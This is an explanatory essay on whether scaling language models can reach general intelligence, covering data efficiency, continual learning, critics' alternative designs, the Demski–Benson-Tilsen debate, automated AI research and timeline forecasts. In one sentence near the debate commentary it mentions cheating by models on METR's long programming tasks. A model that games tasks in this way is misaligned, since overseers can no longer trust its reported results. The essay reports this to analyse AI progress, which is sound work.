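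Abram Demski says in his debate with Benson-Tilsen that these results changed his mind. He now thinks language models' need for so much data isn't fundamental, because modified transformers can reach GPT-2's level with about as much text as a person encounters. GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, or about 7 billion words. If Demski is right, researchers have cut the data needed for that level by a factor of about 70. He expects large developers to adopt similar methods when they run short of text.

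But GPT-2 was a weak model, and a method that needs less data to reach its level may not need less to reach the level of a model that proves theorems. Many of the BabyLM tests concern grammar, such as choosing the correct one of two nearly identical sentences, whereas a 13-year-old can also follow an argument and plan a trip. The entrants also used extra computation to make up for having less data, running the same text through the network many times. In 2024 the organizers found that entries that used more computation generally scored higher. In 2025 they limited entrants to ten passes through the text, partly because children don't hear everything hundreds of times.

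Another experiment bears more directly on how children form concepts. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Part of the network first learned to represent the images without any words, and then the whole system learned which words went with which images. It picked the picture that matched a word from four options about 62 percent of the time. The order of training roughly matches Benson-Tilsen's account of how children learn about chairs, with the concept first and the word later. So a neural network can do a simple version of this kind of learning with little data, at least for objects that look alike.

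Large models can also learn from very little once they are trained. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The model learned to translate into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit in experiments like this came from the example sentences rather than the explanations of grammar. This suggests that the model was matching patterns more than applying rules, though a person learning from the book might also rely mostly on the examples.

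### Learning after training ends

Gemini's knowledge of Kalamang lasted only as long as the book was in the prompt. Developers stop changing a model's parameters when training ends, so a model that spends all day learning how a company keeps its accounts will start the next day with the same parameters. They do this partly for convenience, since one set of parameters can serve millions of people, and a model that kept changing would no longer be the one they had tested for safety.

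There is also a technical obstacle, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters store many different things, so adjusting them for a new task disturbs the old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network to add one to other numbers, then to add two. It could no longer add one by the time it had learned to add two. Pretraining avoids this problem by mixing all the subjects together, but experience at work comes one thing after another.

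The simplest substitute for lasting learning is a long prompt. Several leading models accept about a million tokens, or 750,000 words. An office worker who reads and hears 30,000 words a day would fill that in 25 working days. A standard transformer also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons.

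Saved notes take up less space, but they hold only what someone can put into words. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), compares relying on them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and writing down instructions for the next one. No instructions would enable a beginner to play well on the first attempt.

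Retraining changes a model's parameters. Developers can collect millions of work sessions and train the next model on them, which is one reason new models are better at common kinds of work. Retraining is less useful for preserving what one accountant taught a model about one client, because that information may never enter the training data, and the client might not want it to.

Researchers have made progress on updating models directly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues had a model read a passage, write study notes, and train on them. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. The model got 33.5 percent of answers right after training on the passage alone, and 47 percent after reinforcement learning had taught it to write more useful notes. But when it studied one passage after another, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

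Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting by changing only the small number of parameters that the model used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on a test of older knowledge fell by 89 percent. With their method it fell by 11 percent, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

Idan Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, build on models' ability to learn well from examples in a prompt. They have a model answer with an example in its prompt, then train the same model to give similar answers without the example. In their experiments, one model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. This is closer to learning on the job, but the experiments covered only a few skills in a laboratory. A year of work is much more varied, and nobody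 marks which experiences are worth learning from.

Better memory may not be enough, even for long tasks. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time, with tools for keeping notes. The best model made more money on average than a human volunteer, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. In one typical failure, a model misread a delivery schedule and never recovered. The failures didn't tend to happen when the prompt filled up, so the researchers doubted that a lack of memory had caused them. The models tested are now well over a year old, and the human comparison rests on one person.

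Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect continual training to supply the missing ability. He describes a language model's concepts as fixed and partial. In his view, a model can combine them in new ways, but they don't grow or change to fit a new situation the way a child's idea of a number expands to include fractions and then negative numbers. He thinks more training of the current kind would add more partial concepts, but slowly and only with a lot of data. Tarleton finds it plausible that a clever design for continuous training that involves few new ideas would be enough.

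Researchers could test this by updating a model's parameters on examples of a new concept, then changing the situation so that the concept has to change too. A model that had stored only facts would keep applying the old version. To separate the effect of the update from that of the prompt, they would compare the updated model with an unchanged copy that had the same examples in its prompt. If the updated model adapted better, with no more examples than a person needs, Tarleton's view would look much stronger.

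## If something is missing, how soon could it be supplied?

General intelligence could arrive soon even if scale alone will never produce it, because someone might supply the missing part next year. Supplying missing parts has taken anywhere from months to decades. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* recounts that Frank Rosenblatt designed a network that learned from experience in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules. Such networks took over only after 2012, when computers had become fast enough. By contrast, the disguised block puzzles that seemed to show a missing process in 2024 became much easier for models within months, once OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason.

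### What the surveys asked

In the most quoted survey on scaling, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76 percent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence. The question covered every current approach, though people often cite the result as a verdict on language models.

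The survey had 475 respondents. About a fifth were students, two-thirds worked mainly in academia, and 19 percent did research at companies. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. A little over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body, so the 76 percent is probably a share of a smaller group, not of all 475. The survey is nearly two years old, and reasoning models were new when people answered it.

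The survey question was about method, not time, so someone could believe that scaling won't work and still believe that something else soon will. The researchers who organized the survey thought current systems lacked long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events, according to The Decoder. But their chapter on robots says that the field may already have some or even most of the building blocks for human-level performance, and that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles".

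When surveys ask about time, the answers depend heavily on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) discusses a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey taken the year before. The median date for the full automation of labor was 2116. Putting machines to work takes time, but 69 years is a long delay if they already outperform people at every task, so many respondents probably had no settled forecast.

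### What the critics would build

Yann LeCun told AFP in 2025 that making language models bigger would not be enough to reach human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that predict what will happen in a situation and how an action would change it. His design is called JEPA, for joint embedding predictive architecture. One network turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers that describes it. A second network predicts the list that would describe the hidden part, and training reduces the distance between the predicted list and the real one. The system therefore doesn't have to predict how every leaf on a tree will move. The training method also has to prevent the system from describing everything with the same numbers, which would make prediction trivial.

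A robot can use such a model to plan. It predicts the result of each of several possible movements and makes the one whose result looks most like the goal. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. For now this works only for fairly short, specific tasks. LeCun hopes the same method will handle something like launching a product, but that is untested.

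Richard Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* many people read as an argument for scaling, thinks language models learn from the wrong source. In his view, they learn what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He would build agents that keep learning from experience throughout their lives. One of the methods he favors is temporal difference learning, which he and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s:

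new estimate = *V* + α(*r* + *V*′ − *V*)

Suppose a driver expects to get home in 30 minutes (*V*). After 10 minutes (*r*), the driver hits a traffic jam and now expects to need another 35 (*V*′). The trip will apparently take 45 minutes, 15 more than expected. If α is 0.1, the driver's estimate for next time rises by a tenth of the error, to 31.5 minutes, and the driver can correct it before arriving. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine cells signal errors of this kind. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards already lets language models learn from the results of their actions, but only until training ends.

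François Chollet cofounded Ndea in 2025 to combine neural networks with program synthesis, which means searching for a short program that reproduces a few examples. If a program has six steps and each could be any of 100 instructions, a computer has to search through 10¹² programs. If a neural network can narrow each step to five plausible instructions, only 15,625 remain. Astra did something related when it wrote its own search programs for the ARC games, so this approach may already be merging with the language model research it was meant to replace.

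Gary Marcus also wants a hybrid, one that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, stored knowledge, and models of how the world works. In AAAI's survey, 62 percent of the researchers who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Models have since proved difficult theorems with much less symbolic machinery than that, though they often rely on Lean to check the steps.

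Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, has said the least about his plans, and his company has published almost nothing about its methods. He calls the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and says "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He wants a system that learns new things as reliably as a person does, and has suggested that emotions help people do this by letting them sense early on whether they are doing well.

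These critics disagree about what is missing, but several don't think it is far off. LeCun said in 2024 that his program would take years, "if not a decade". Sutskever said in 2025 that a system that learns like a person was 5 to 20 years away. Chollet then expected general intelligence around 2030, and has since moved his forecast earlier.

On the other side, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in early 2025 that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said general intelligence could come as early as 2026. Neither prediction implies that present methods are enough, though Amodei largely believes they are. He has long argued that progress depends mainly on large amounts of computation, plentiful, good and varied data, and a training goal that developers can keep scaling up, and he regards reinforcement learning as a continuation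 of this approach. Fortune notes that predictions like these help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. The critics who have founded companies also need to convince investors.

Transformer adds that language models might reach general intelligence before any of the alternatives are ready, even if one of them is better. The hundreds of billions of dollars already spent on language models give them a large head start.

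### What past progress justifies

In a 2025 debate, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen tried to write out the argument he thought people were making when they confidently predicted short timelines. It was that models may still be bad at tasks that require real creativity, but they will soon succeed at those too, because they keep succeeding at new tasks. He asked what justifies that inference. Success at one kind of task is evidence about another kind only if both depend on the same abilities.

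Abram Demski compared the improvement of models to water rising behind a dam. He said the water had risen exponentially from under an inch to several feet, so it seemed odd to insist that it couldn't overflow soon. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water came from a second dam upstream, which people had now opened completely, meaning that models had improved by absorbing what people had already written and that this supply was running out. Demski thought that much of the water had yet to arrive. He also thought that models that had absorbed all of human knowledge might help researchers find the next method.

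Benson-Tilsen argued by analogy that if the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, it doesn't follow that a horse-drawn carriage will one day pull a skyscraper. Vehicles did become much more powerful, but only because engineers invented engines. He accepts that AI will keep improving, but he expects the improvement to require strange new ideas, and he doesn't see how anyone can predict when those will come.

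The two men disagree less about scale than it seems. Demski said he would give superintelligence, meaning AI that does almost anything better than people, at most a 10 percent chance by July 2030 if only the size of training runs changed. At recent rates, training runs would grow 568-fold by then. His overall estimate was much higher because developers had found new methods when the old ones stopped producing gains. They had made about one major change every two years, adding training on human preferences with ChatGPT in 2022 and training on checkable problems with o1 in 2024.

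How soon anything missing could be supplied depends on how many changes are still needed. Suppose they arrive at random, on average once every two years, or once a year if AI doubles the pace of research. The table gives the chance that enough of them arrive within five years.

| Changes still needed | One every two years | One a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 99% |
| 2 | 71% | 96% |
| 3 | 46% | 88% |
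| 5 | 11% | 56% |
| 10 | Under 0.1% | 3% |

Whether AI speeds up research matters most to people who think the number of changes needed is between two and ten. Someone who thinks one or two are needed should expect general intelligence soon even without the speedup, while someone who thinks ten are needed shouldn't expect it within five years even with it. Neither Demski nor Benson-Tilsen said how many are needed, and Benson-Tilsen would also reject the rate, because he doubts that the changes of 2022 and 2024 were the kind of idea that is missing. By the end of the debate, Demski had lowered his chance of superintelligence by 2030 from about 50 percent to about 30 percent. He thought that meeting that date would take either one or two more such changes or scaling that worked before the money ran out.

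### Removing obstacles one at a time

Mateusz Bagiński objected that Demski was answering each weakness of language models with a plausible remedy, when he should have expected further weaknesses that nobody had described yet. Bagiński borrowed this objection from arguments about AI safety, where an optimist may have a good answer to every danger a pessimist names and still die of one that neither thought of. Safety researchers therefore want a systematic solution, and Bagiński thought that a confident forecast of superintelligence also needed a systematic understanding of intelligence.

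Demski answered that the two cases differ in what happens after a mistake. With a superintelligent system, the first uncaught problem could be fatal. But when a new training method doesn't work, researchers can try another, so they don't need a theory that covers every obstacle in advance.

This seems right as an answer to the claim that researchers will get stuck forever, but it is a weaker answer to when they will finish, since someone with unlimited attempts may still need a great many. The timing also depends on how long each attempt takes. If researchers can test an idea in an hour, they can test thousands in a year. If each test requires a large training run that takes three months, they can test 20 ideas in five years, unless they can afford several runs at once. They also have to recognize success, and a better method for learning from a year of work might do no better than the old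 one on any test that lasts an afternoon.

Demski thinks AI research is well suited to trial and error, because people can run a program and see whether it works. He also thinks most improvements are of ordinary size, and Genewein and colleagues give some support for this. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen about threefold a year, and they attribute this largely to many small changes and less to breakthroughs like the transformer. But reaching a known level of performance with less computation isn't necessarily a step toward an ability that no model has.

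### Could models find the missing part themselves?

Demski's second answer to Bagiński was that people may not have to remove all the obstacles, because language models could become good enough at AI research to take over the job despite keeping some basic weaknesses. He pointed out that the field has far more ideas than it has properly tried. A professor may have a plan for a whole artificial mind that would take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build. If models could write the code in a few weeks, researchers could test all the neglected plans, combine the ones that worked, and learn from the results much sooner.

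If language models are missing something, the idea that would supply it may already be published, and a model could then help find it without originating anything. The change that produced o1 combined ideas that were already in print. Reinforcement learning was decades old before developers used it to train models to reason, and people had been getting better answers by asking models to write out their steps since at least 2022.

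Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up research toward general intelligence, but doubts that it will much more than double the pace. He thinks the missing ideas are the kind that most researchers never have and a few have once, after a long struggle with a problem. Ten times as much free time wouldn't produce ten times as many of them. He also thinks the leading companies aren't looking for these ideas, so their speed makes little difference. He gave their current work less than a 4 percent chance of leading to general intelligence by 2030.

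Demski had wanted to say that even if current models had no creativity, the coming wave of AI-assisted research would change that. Near the end, he conceded that, depending on what one means by creativity, there might be no such wave if models had none. His argument therefore needs models to be at least slightly creative already. He believes they are, but Benson-Tilsen said he still hadn't heard much evidence for it. The mathematics of 2026 is better evidence than either of them had, though it comes from problems that people had already stated.

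A commenter on the debate thought the worry should be about skills such as following a plan for a long time and catching one's own bad reasoning, rather than about creativity. Models in 2025 were very bad at running a simulated vending machine business, which takes those skills, and the commenter suspected that serious research needs them too. A model that can't catch its own bad reasoning will produce false results faster than anyone can check them. Another commenter replied that models hadn't been trained for such tasks yet. Models have since become much better at long programming tasks, which supports the second commenter, but the cheating that METR found suggests that the first was partly right.

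Some evidence now comes from Anthropic, which reported in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may be a poor judge of who led a project. Even so, rating errors alone can't easily explain such a large rise in six months, unless the raters changed too.

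Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is not very surprising, because if Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the pace would rise by only 35 percent (1/0.74). AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by proposing changes and keeping the ones that score best, is a smaller example of the same effect. It made one important calculation in training Google's Gemini models 23 percent faster, which shortened total training time by 1 percent.

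Anthropic's finding fits Benson-Tilsen's guess about a factor of two, but doesn't really test it, because he was talking about research toward the missing ideas and Anthropic measured the research it was already doing. A company could double the pace of its existing research without getting any closer to those ideas.

So some parts of AI research may need the missing ability, while others don't. Writing code, running experiments and tuning settings evidently don't need it, since models already do much of this work. Choosing what to study might, since experts rejected both the agents' answers to unpublished research questions and the models' designs for new tests. If good choices limit progress, automating everything else will produce more experiments than people can use. But people can keep making these choices for a while, with much faster assistants, and Demski's argument requires only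 that at first.

### Whether the loop speeds up or dies out

If AI eventually takes over all AI research, better software would let the same chips run more automated researchers, and these would improve the software further. But researchers usually find the easy improvements first, so each new gain takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Let *r* be the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. If the number of chips stays the same, each doubling of the total takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before. With an *r* of 1.2, each takes 13 percent less time than the last. If the first takes a year, all the doublings together take 7.7 years, after which the formula predicts infinite progress. With an *r* of 0.8, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last, so progress continues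 but its growth rate keeps falling.

Such growth can't become infinite in the real world. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles to turn it into an S-shaped curve long before then, but say that nobody knows where those obstacles would begin to matter. Estimates of *r* for several kinds of software fall on both sides of 1, with wide margins of error. Experiments also need chips, so a million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

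The formula also treats all improvements as the same kind. If models become a thousand times cheaper to run but still can't form the concepts that the next step requires, the loop will produce a lot more of the present kind of intelligence at low cost. But if a low-cost search through existing ideas is enough to find the missing process, the loop could supply it quickly and then speed up because of it.

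### What the answer changes

Demski thinks that if superintelligence hasn't arrived by about 2028 or 2030, its chance of arriving in any given year will drop sharply. Developers have been spending several times as much on each generation of training runs as on the last, and he thinks they can't continue at that rate much longer than that because the next steps would cost trillions of dollars. Progress would then have less funding, and the failure to reach superintelligence would itself be evidence that something is missing. Benson-Tilsen found this forecast puzzling. He argued that if nobody knows how many ideas are needed, the probability should be spread over many decades, without a sharp drop around 2030. Demski could be right about when spending growth will slow even if Benson-Tilsen is right that nobody can predict when the ideas will arrive.

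The commenter who stressed planning said they would raise their probability for short forecasts to at least 75 percent if models could do realistic programming tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, so the condition may not have been fully met, but a forecast tied to a result is still much easier to learn from than one that gives only a date.

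Sarma and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who had language models write most of their first draft, recommend that governments plan the same way. They advise governments to prepare for several possible futures rather than a single date, and to decide in advance what evidence would make them change course. Their triggers include AI doing more than half of AI research with little human help, and a system completing a software project of several weeks by itself. Anthropic's 26 percent is about halfway to the first trigger, although it comes from one company and "leading" research under supervision is less than automating it.

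For people trying to reduce the risks of AI, which projects are worth doing depends on when general intelligence will arrive. If it is a few years away, they should concentrate on the systems companies are building now, for example by monitoring them for dangerous behavior or writing rules that could take effect quickly. If it is decades away, they have time to train new researchers, develop better theories and build international institutions. Benson-Tilsen entered the debate because he thinks the field puts far too much effort into plans that help only if general intelligence arrives within ten years.

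Disagreement about dates can change how effort should be divided between plans. Suppose one plan is for an early arrival and another is for a late one, both are equally good, and each doubling of the effort spent on a plan adds the same benefit. The best share of effort for the early plan is then equal to the probability of an early arrival. Demski's forecast for 2030 would justify putting 30 percent of the effort into plans for the next few years, and Benson-Tilsen's less than 4 percent.

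In practice, the plans differ in quality and in deadline. Work on the early case is useless if it comes too late, while work on the late case can often wait a few years with little harm. That is a reason to put more effort into the early case than its probability suggests. Some conclusions don't depend on the date. Benson-Tilsen thinks even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would be reason enough for companies to stop, and Demski also wants research on general intelligence to stop.

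But some plans for the late case also have to start now, because they take decades to work. Benson-Tilsen helped found the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic methods that parents could use to influence their children's traits, including intelligence. He hopes that more capable people would have a better chance of making AI safe. Even if such methods were ready in 2030, the first children born with their help wouldn't be old enough to do research until the 2050s.
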